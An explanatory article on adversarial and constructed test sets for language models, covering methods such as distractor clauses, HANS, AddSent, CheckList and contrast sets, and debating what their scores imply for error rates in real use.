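# Adversarial Test Sets for Language Models and What They Show About Robustness in Real Use

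## What an adversarial test set is and what robustness means

Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. An adversarial test set is a benchmark whose makers wrote, altered or selected items to make models fail, hoping to find weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. People disagree about what a score on such a set implies for the model in everyday use.

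In one school arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Adding that five of the Sunday kiwis were a bit smaller than average doesn't change the total. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows replies to this version from two models of that year, o1-mini and Llama3-8B. Both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

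The added remark is a distractor clause, a statement that looks relevant to a question but should not affect its answer. The answer 185 is wrong, but it is much less clear what the mistake means for someone who wants the model to check invoices.

### How researchers make these sets

The easiest method is automatic perturbation, in which a program makes a small change to an existing item, such as a typo or a synonym, and keeps the original answer key. *perturber* (2026), a software service, offers 68 such changes in 11 families. Some programs apply changes without checking how any model responds, while others search for a change that makes one particular model, the target model, fail. TextFooler, an example given in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), swaps keywords for others of similar meaning to mislead the model. In *Brittlebench* (2026), ordinary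 typos and spacing changes still lowered the accuracy of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, by several points.

A researcher can also turn a question into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables. A program then fills in the variables many times to produce versions that all need the same reasoning steps. The template also needs conditions on the values, such as that a division must give a whole number. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 100 templates and generated 50 versions of each.

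Distractor clauses can be added to fixed questions or to templates. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems before the kiwi problem appeared. A model can now draft the clauses. For *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three candidates per template, and the researchers read a sample of the finished questions to check that each sounded natural and still had the same answer. They also wrote harmless filler clauses containing the same numbers, to separate the effect of a clause's meaning from the effect of an extra number.

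Adversarial filtering starts with existing items and removes those that a model finds easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied it using AFLite, an algorithm that removes items over repeated rounds. Current benchmarks use simpler methods. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that take images as well as text, started with 2,200 generated candidate questions and gave them to four models. The 1,013 questions that at most two of the four answered correctly went on to human reviewers. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) keeps only the groups of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst. Leading models scored so high on the full pool of 599 tasks that it was hard to tell them apart.

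In model-in-the-loop collection, people write test items and see as they go whether a model fails on them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave paid writers a short passage and a label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither). The writer had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label wrongly, with up to five tries per passage in the first round. Other people then checked each statement the model had mislabeled, and only confirmed model errors could enter the test set.

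Experts can write contrast sets by hand without using a model. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit existing test items slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. In one item about the order of two events in an astronaut's career, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order. On their strictest measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group of related items correctly. Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, in which the model's answer changes but the right answer does not. They are right under that narrow definition, but contrast sets still belong in this discussion because experts alter the items to expose errors that the original test misses, and readers draw similar conclusions from the scores.

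### Three kinds of error

People use "robustness" just as loosely. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of language processing, defines it as a model's accuracy on a distribution other than the one it was trained on. A distribution is the mix of inputs from which a dataset or a stream of requests comes. The two distributions can differ because somebody altered the inputs on purpose, or because people make different grammar errors, speak another dialect or ask about another subject. Accuracy under either kind of difference is called robustness, and it is easy to confuse the two kinds.

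Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to an input $x$, and $y$ the right answer. $P$ is the distribution of inputs that people give the model in use, and $Q$ is the distribution the constructed set is drawn from. $B(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to $x$, including no change.

- Error in use: $\mathrm{Err}_P(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x)\neq y]$. This is the share of real inputs that the model gets wrong.
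- Constructed-set error: $\mathrm{Err}_Q(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[f(x)\neq y]$. This is the share of constructed items that the model gets wrong.
- Worst-case error: $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wc}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[\text{some } x'\in B(x) \text{ has } f(x')\neq y]$. This is the share of real inputs for which at least one allowed change makes the model wrong.

All of this assumes that one can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is harder for open-ended text than for arithmetic. Worst-case error is never below error in use, because leaving the input alone counts as an allowed change. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note this for their version of the definitions in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Beyond that, knowing one of the three numbers tells you little about the others.

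BERT, the target model in the first round of Adversarial NLI, scored 0% on that round's test set because the set was designed to contain only BERT's errors. On SNLI, a standard dataset for the same task, it scored 91.3%. Even writers who were offered a bonus for fooling BERT produced a confirmed error in only 18.3% of their attempts. When Nie and colleagues added the first round's training examples, BERT's accuracy on the adversarial set rose to 44.2%, while its accuracy on SNLI stayed at 91.3%. SNLI is also crowdsourced, so neither score measures how often BERT fails in real use. Bowman and Dahl (2021) note in a footnote to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that any model that makes errors could face a benchmark consisting entirely of them.

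For a filtered set, the relation between the kept items and the original pool is simple arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives it for the difference between two models, and it holds in the same form for one model's error. If the filter removes a share $W$ of the items, then

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{all}}=(1-W)\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{kept}}+W\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{removed}}.$$

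A score on the kept items does not determine the last term. The counts in ARCH-B show how much filtering can lower a score. On the 1,013 questions that survived the filter, the four screening models were right 36% of the time on average. At least three of the four answered each of the other 1,187 correctly, so their average over all 2,200 candidates must lie between 57% and 71%. The models and the question generator are the same in both figures, so the filter accounts for the whole gap.

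Ordinary benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks for knowledge graphs, recommendation and search, and found that seven left out between a fifth and nearly all of the population they came from. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark score as an average over the benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions. If two models do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones, the gap between their scores depends on how many of the questions are hard. If each model is better at a different level of difficulty, changing the mix can reverse their ranking. A set that keeps only the questions models find hard is an extreme case, because it gives easy questions no weight.

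When the constructed items are new text and not a subset of anything, a more general result applies. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for two-way classification that

$$\mathrm{Err}_P(f)\le \mathrm{Err}_Q(f)+d(P,Q)+r.$$

Here $d(P,Q)$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs, and $r$ measures how much the right answers differ between the two. If no set of inputs differs in probability by more than 0.02, then $d$ is at most 0.04, and a low error on $Q$ guarantees a fairly low error on $P$. If $P$ and $Q$ hardly overlap, $d$ approaches 2. The bound is then greater than 1, so it gives no information about error in use, because no model's error rate can exceed 1.

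School problems about small kiwis and a company's customer emails hardly overlap, but errors on the two could still be related, because a model might misread both in the same way. That connection would come from the model rather than from any similarity between the texts, so researchers would have to show it by experiment.

Worst-case error can also differ greatly from error in use. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels, and the allowed change is as wide as a stripe. A classifier that labels every number correctly has an ordinary error of 0% and a worst-case error of 100%, since a small shift into the next stripe always flips its output. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything scores 50% on both. Part of this seems to be an artefact of the definition, because the shift changes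 the number's correct label and the classifier is marked wrong for giving the new one. The same thing happens with text whenever the allowed edits include some that change the right answer.

Nobody can compute a language model's worst-case error over every rewording of a question because there are too many, so an attack program tries only some of them. If none of its edits change the correct answer, the errors it finds set a lower limit on worst-case error, but a failed attack doesn't rule out errors on rewordings it didn't try. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates resistance to the worst attack from stability, which is how little a model's outputs vary when its input changes slightly; by that definition, a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is perfectly stable.

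### Two inferences that do not follow

Readers of constructed-set scores nevertheless draw conclusions about use, in both directions.

A low $\mathrm{Err}_Q$ on a constructed set does not establish a low $\mathrm{Err}_P$ in use. Gardner and colleagues claim only "negative predictive power" for their own contrast sets. A failure reveals a gap in the model's grasp of the task, but a pass cannot confirm that there is none, because nobody can label every input near a given item. They add that the same limit applies to adversarial sets and ordinary test sets. A model that answers 190 despite the clause about small kiwis has shown that it can ignore that clause, and perhaps others like it, but not that it can cope with a customer who changes their mind halfway through a message.

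A failure on a correctly labelled item proves that the model gets some inputs wrong, but not how often such inputs occur in use. A high error rate on the constructed set, $\mathrm{Err}_Q$, therefore does not imply a high error rate in use, $\mathrm{Err}_P$. Suppose that clauses like the one about the kiwis appear in one request in a thousand, and that the model gets every such request wrong. These requests then add 0.1 percentage points to its error in use. If they appear in one request in five, they add 20 points, although the score on the constructed set is the same in both cases. This calculation does not hold when a deliberate attacker chooses the inputs. Bowman and Dahl make a related point about test design, that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

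Neither inference is logically valid, but scores on constructed sets might still predict errors in use. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the link between the two was relatively underexplored. There are three positions in the debate, some of which are compatible. Supporters of constructed tests argue that they expose real weaknesses, such as being misled by an irrelevant remark, that ordinary benchmarks hide and that will matter outside the test. Others argue that a high score does not show robustness in use, because a test covers only the changes that its makers thought of or their programs could generate. The third position is that a low score makes a model look worse than it is, because the makers chose items to make it fail, sometimes including items whose answers people disagree on.

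## The case for testing models on constructed examples

Supporters of constructed tests point to a flaw in how researchers usually make ordinary ones. Researchers collect a large set of questions and answers, split it at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. Any accidental pattern in the collection then appears in both parts, and a model that learns it gains points without doing the task. In SNLI, as Gardner and colleagues point out, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. In DROP, a set of reading questions that call for arithmetic, 2 is the most common answer to questions starting with "How many".

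Suppose a shortcut $s(x)$ gives the right answer $y$ on all but a small share $\delta$ of the items in a test distribution $T$:

$$\delta=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}[s(x)\neq y].$$

Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer on a fraction $\delta$ of test items. A model that follows the shortcut scores $1-\delta$, and a model that has mastered the task scores 1. If $\delta$ is 0.01, their scores differ by one percentage point, and adding items from the same distribution won't widen the gap. On items where the shortcut fails, the two models score 0 and 1. Natural data may contain very few such items, so supporters of constructed tests write them.

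### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied this reasoning to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. Matching words gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

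McCoy and colleagues counted how often the shortcut works in MNLI, a crowdsourced training set of 392,702 pairs. It gave the right answer in 2,158 pairs and the wrong one in 261. If the MNLI test set has a similar mix, a model that always uses the shortcut on such pairs loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The 261 natural exceptions would also make a poor test. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could get those right by using another shortcut that treats any such negation as a contradiction.

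The HANS test set contains 1,000 examples from each of 30 templates. It tests whether models rely on word overlap or on two narrower versions of that shortcut, and each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its items. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on that half. On the other half, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT failed every item that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

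HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowdworkers scored 76% on it, and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so the shortcut doesn't seem to explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with 30,000 added pairs built like those in HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, but its accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that test barely reflected the change. But when the added pairs left out passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, BERT got every one of those wrong, probably because it had learned that passives never imply anything.

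The gap still appears when researchers repeat the training. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS items where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. A training method meant to weaken shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, with wide variation between runs, and lowered the MNLI score by less than a percentage point. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered that the second sentence follows from the first for 94.7% of HANS items, although it does in only half. BERT dates from 2018, so its scores are weak evidence about today's chat models, but they do show that the weakness returns when a model is trained on the same data.

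### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had earlier looked for a similar weakness in models that answer questions about a text. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Their procedure, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it:

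1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else, by swapping in antonyms and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
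4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

The program tries each remaining sentence at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that lowers the target model's score the most. The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the right one.

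People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop comes from the procedure, which counts the worst result over up to five versions of an item, so an occasional slip on any version lowers the score. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because it adds one randomly chosen approved sentence without querying a model. People then scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points. The sixteen models' published scores average 46.6, a loss of almost 29 points. Later models did much better. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) reports that one from 2019 reached 69 on the harder AddSent version.

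Jia and Liang also checked whether the added sentence caused the errors. When adding it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four models they studied most closely took their answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. In 100 failures of one model, they found only one added sentence that could pass for an answer to the question.

One model's AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after retraining on similar distracting sentences. When Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. They needed this second constructed set to find that the model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject familiar fake answers like "Central Park".

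### CheckList and contrast sets

HANS and AddSent each test for one suspected weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed a more systematic method called CheckList, modelled on software testing. The tester lists skills that a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. The failure rates below are from late 2019 and are for Google's commercial sentiment analysis service, which rated how positive or negative a text was.

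| Test type | What should happen | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The model gets a simple case right | "I didn't love the food." is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the output alone | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A relevant change does not move the output the wrong way | Adding "You are lame." must not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

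Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so nobody has to know the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore run them on real airline tweets, which partly answers the complaint that constructed items look nothing like real text.

Two of their results show that an ordinary score can hide a weakness. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on movie reviews. The models looked about equally good at negation on the natural test sentences that contained one, scoring 91.5% and 93.9%. But on constructed sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

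The other result concerns a larger BERT model with an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD. Ribeiro and colleagues gave it a passage in which John is not a doctor and Mary is, and asked who is a doctor. It gave the wrong person 89.1% of the time when a man's name came first and a woman's second, but only 3.2% of the time when the genders were reversed. The sentences are otherwise the same, which is rare in natural text, so the gender of the names must account for the difference.

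CheckList also helped Microsoft's sentiment analysis team find many errors it had not known about, even though the team already had its own tests for negation and had been fixing errors that customers reported. The team found these errors in a session of about five hours, in which it came up with roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them.

Contrast sets apply the same idea to existing test items. Gardner and colleagues call their all-or-nothing score consistency. For a model $f$ and $n$ groups $S_i$, each made up of an original item and its edited versions, it is

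$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in S_i}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Gardner and colleagues' clearest example comes from parsing, the task of working out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that decides from the words "demanded talks with" alone gets one sentence right and the other wrong, for an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. The parser they tested had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but its consistency on such pairs was 17.3%.

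Model scores fell on all ten datasets. A DROP model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items, with a consistency of 39.0%. A film review classifier's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. The researchers also tested themselves on items that colleagues had edited. They scored 94.3% on film reviews before the edits and 93.9% after, but their score on one reading dataset fell from 95.2 to 88.4.

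Consistency is always the hardest of these measures because a model must get several answers right to score one point, so a low value alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. Multiplying the accuracies on the original and edited items gives a rough estimate of the consistency to expect if errors were independent. For film reviews the product is 79%, almost exactly what the model achieved, so a shortcut isn't needed to explain the result. For the parser it is about 30%, well above the actual 17.3%. The parser tends to get one sentence of a pair right and the other wrong, as it would if it relied on a shortcut.

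In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) examined whether larger models still had these problems. They trained 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, to recognise when two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. All scored above 89% on the standard test. Their accuracy on CheckList tests was much lower and varied widely, down to 51% for OPT-125M, one of the smallest, which is about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no task. No model reached 95% accuracy on even half of the 53 tests, and on seven tests none scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on some tests a larger version scored at least 10 points lower than a smaller one.

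Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets. The model's training had included data from nearly all the datasets concerned, but on every dataset its consistency was well below its ordinary score. It did much better than the models of 2020 on film reviews and some reading tasks, but not on DROP. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help. The study left out the largest commercial models of its time, so it now mainly shows what moderate scaling failed to fix.

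### Results from 2025 and 2026

The argument needs some adjustment for current chat models, because nobody trains them on one dataset and tests them on a random slice of it. But they can still learn accidental regularities. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answered "France", apparently because the nonsense has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

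This example is more striking than most. Shaib and colleagues trained models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. When the pattern was filled with random words, the versions trained to follow instructions gave the expected answer at most 24% of the time. A test that replaced key words with their opposites gives better evidence. The largest model still gave the expected answer 93% of the time in that test, compared with 40% when the meaning was intact but the pattern came from another subject. The researchers had created this link between subject and sentence pattern themselves, but they found signs of similar links in released models, including GPT-4o.

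Famous problems are another source of shortcuts, because their solutions may appear many times in a model's training data. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, while a hundred people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Every model scored lower on the altered versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop.

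Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could complete it almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. In a test that used only the original riddles, memorisation would have appeared only to help.

There are other possible explanations. A question that ends "How is this possible?" can lead the reader to look for a trick, although the main scoring accepted any answer that made logical sense. The models also ran without extended reasoning. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) suggests that this explains only part of the result. The best of the 11 models tested were nearly perfect on 25 classic puzzles but much worse on 149 variants with different answers. Prompting the models to think in a structured way reliably helped but did not close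 the gap.

A model might also treat the altered wording as a typo and answer the question the user seems to have meant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this with subtly changed school-level problems, on which scores fell by more than half on average. Telling the models that the problem was correct as written raised scores somewhat, so part of the drop may come from models correcting supposed typos, but most of it remained. In one case from *ReverseMath* (2026), a model worked out the correct answer to a reversed problem, −1, but then kept reasoning and changed it to 20, the answer to the original problem. Models returned to the original answer less often on newer benchmarks, which is consistent with their having memorized the older ones.

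*The Model Says Walk* (2026) uses an example that does not depend on a famous text. A user wants their car cleaned, says the car wash is 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Six of seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings, and across this and two similar scenarios those six got 9 of 108 prompts right. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the user's goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. The models seem to rely on a link between short distances and walking. However, the test measured the probabilities for an immediate answer, so the models had no room to reason first.

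*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) is closer to a real application. It tests misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English, using nearly identical pairs of texts to check whether a model can tell a slur used as an insult from one that someone quotes or condemns. The share of pairs with both answers right ranged from about 0.68 to 1.000, though the paper calls the top result an "optimistic author-model ceiling". A moderation system that got only one text in each pair right would be 50% accurate but of no use for telling these cases apart.

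### What supporters claim

Supporters claim that a failure on a constructed example proves a weakness exists, and that a pattern of failures can reveal its cause and so help predict which other inputs the model is likely to get wrong. Retraining BERT on HANS-like pairs improved its scores on a separate set of sentences about comparisons, with different vocabulary, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to McCoy and colleagues' templates.

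Ribeiro and colleagues don't claim that a model that passes their tests is free of faults. When some of the commercial services passed their simple fairness tests, the researchers concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". They also mean CheckList to complement ordinary benchmarks, not replace them.

A constructed failure also doesn't show how often the weakness matters. Ribeiro and colleagues had testers rate the errors they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (too serious for any model in production). These ratings measure how bad an error would be, and a team can use them to decide what to fix first. They don't measure how often customers would encounter the error, and neither do scores on HANS or AddSent.

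## The case that passing constructed tests does not show robustness in use

A company could train its model until clauses like the one about the small kiwis almost never mislead it, and its customers might hardly notice. Critics accept that the model has improved on these clauses, but they doubt that this makes it much more reliable in use. The tested change may be rare in real requests, which can also combine several faults or contain faults that nobody tested. The model may have trained on the test itself, and many of the test sets target models that are now years old.

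### Errors in use as a weighted sum

The point about rarity is easiest to see with numbers. Divide the requests that a model receives into types that don't overlap. Let $p_i$ be the share of requests that belong to type $i$, and $e_i$ the model's error rate on that type. Then

$$\mathrm{Err}_P(f)=\sum_i p_i\,e_i .$$

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use a sum of this form to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use. They call the shares the operational profile, a software engineering term for how people will use a program. A constructed test estimates only one of the error rates, so the shares and the other error rates have to be estimated some other way.

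The figures in this example are invented. A developer fixes the model's trouble with distractor clauses and changes nothing else.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Error before | Error after | Points of total error, before | Points of total error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 2% | 2% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Ordinary messy | 7.9% | 10% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rare and untested | 2% | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
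| With a distractor clause | 0.1% | 60% | 2% | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| All | 100% | | | 3.45 | 3.39 |

Extra training raises the model's score on a test of distractor clauses from 40% to 98%, but its error rate across all requests falls only from 3.45% to about 3.39%. If the service handles a million requests a day, the training prevents 580 wrong answers a day and leaves 33,920. Lowering the error rate on ordinary messy requests from 10% to 9% would have prevented 790. If the training had also raised the error rate on clean requests from 2% to 2.1%, the overall rate would have risen to 3.48%.

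If distractor clauses appeared in 5% of requests, the same fix would remove 2.9 percentage points of error. The sum also counts all errors equally, although a wrong invoice total may cost far more than a clumsy summary. A company that multiplies each term by the cost of that kind of error could reasonably decide to fix a rare fault first.

Shares are also hard to estimate. In their running example, Zhao and colleagues classified points in a square, which they could divide into 62,500 small cells. They assumed that their data represented future use, but warn that this assumption may not hold in practice because developers often collect training data so that every category is well covered. Text has no such grid, so anyone who applies the sum to a chatbot has to choose the types by hand, and the error rate for a type like "ordinary messy" is an average over many kinds of mess.

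### Which alterations occur in use

*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers probably waste much of their testing effort on failures that users will rarely meet. It cites a 1984 study of conventional software, which found that about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of ordinary running to appear. This is less reassuring for a popular product, because a million copies running at once accumulate 5,000 years of running in about two days, though such a bug would still affect very few requests.

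One proposal is to search for errors on inputs that users are likely to produce. It isn't enough for an input to look realistic, because a sentence can read naturally even if almost nobody writes it. The proposal leaves out malicious attackers, whose behaviour is hard to describe with a fixed distribution.

Some common alterations of text look unlikely to occur in real use. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) describes paraphrases and inserted irrelevant context as "largely theoretical" edits meant to probe a model. It includes among these the sentences that Shi and colleagues added to arithmetic problems. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) sort alterations into eight kinds and mark whether ordinary users, attackers or both would produce them. Distraction, such as adding "True is not False", is the only kind they assign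 to attackers alone.

Distracting text is also the largest category in AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of the older GLUE collection of language tasks. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists 1,013 items of this kind among the 4,978 in its test set. The distractions are random web addresses, user handles and phrases like "and true is true". A model could gain many points on AdvGLUE by learning to ignore text that few customers would write. But the labels from Chen and colleagues are judgments, not counts of real messages, and customers seem much more likely to paste a web address than to write "and true is true".

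The rarity argument is much weaker against tests of typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) points out that typos are a normal part of what people type, and that tests on clean text often overestimate performance in use. It generates typos from each language's keyboard layout, so the errors resemble slips people make.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and concluded that the sets do not represent ordinary traffic. It does not claim that they fail to represent attacks, because a set can differ greatly from ordinary use and still closely resemble what attackers send.

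### Combined faults and untested ones

In real use, even common faults rarely occur alone. A message that a customer dictates on a train might contain two misheard words, half of a quoted email and a question that changes midway. Researchers usually measure such faults separately. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticises earlier work on a shared set of school arithmetic problems for applying one kind of change at one strength and reporting a single drop in accuracy. Its own tests use seven kinds of change at increasing strengths.

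Testing each change to the text separately does not show their combined effect. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% on clean text, 4% with typos and 4% with an irrelevant sentence. If the two increases add up, the error rate with both changes is 6%, but it could be much higher. For example, a model may use the surrounding words to work out a misspelled one, which is harder when those words are misspelled too.

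In 362 of AdvGLUE's test items, about 7%, an attack program could combine several kinds of word-level change. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues discarded word-level items with more than 15% of their words changed. This helps keep the original answer valid, but it also removes the messiest text.

Faults that nobody has tested are harder to reason about. Let $U$ be the share of requests that belong to untested types. The error rate on them could be anything from 0 to 1, so

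$$\sum_{\text{tested}}p_i e_i\ \le\ \mathrm{Err}_P(f)\ \le\ \sum_{\text{tested}}p_i e_i+U .$$

In the invented example, $U$ is 2%. If all the other figures were known, total error could still be anywhere from 2.65% to 4.65% before the fix, and from 2.59% to 4.59% after it. The range is two percentage points wide, and the fix lowered it by 0.06 percentage points.

Test sets can miss a whole type of error, as Japanese typing shows. People usually enter the sounds of a word, and software converts them into characters, sometimes choosing those for a different word that sounds the same. The result contains no misspelling in the English sense. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most research on typos focuses on English and pays little attention to these conversion errors, although a Chinese benchmark covers similar ones. There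 is a newer gap in testing voice input. Some services now use an AI model to transcribe speech, so the chatbot receives a rewrite of what the user said. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* found no earlier study of this case.

Whether a model seems to pass can depend on how the test changes its questions. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), every model coped fairly well when the test substituted words in mathematics problems. Across all 13 transformations, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. But models with downloadable weights did much worse when the test distorted the order or layout of the text, and some fell to 0% on certain transformations. A test set containing only word substitutions would have missed most of this difference. Few users scramble their questions in these ways, so the result is better evidence of the limits of a narrow test than of errors in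 real use.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Most adversarial sets are public, so a developer can train on them, either on purpose or by collecting web text that contains them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, measured how little training it takes to remove a failure. They trained a model on an ordinary dataset and tested it on ordinary items and on a challenge set, their term for a set on which such models do badly. Then they trained it further on a small number of challenge examples, separate from the ones in the test, and ran both tests again.

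They interpret the possible results as follows:

- The challenge score rises close to the ordinary score, which itself holds steady. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model can learn them easily.
- Neither score changes. The model probably has a more basic weakness that a few examples can't repair.
- The ordinary score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because the right answers are distributed differently or because one dataset contains a giveaway pattern that the other lacks.

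All three occurred. The first five rows below are for ESIM, a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and the last is for BiDAF, a reading comprehension model.

| Challenge set | What makes it difficult | Gap between the two scores | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Held |
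| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change | Held |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the first sentence | Little change, from a gap of only 2.5% | Held |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Closed with 100 examples | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph | Over 60% closed with 400 examples | Fell by about 7% |

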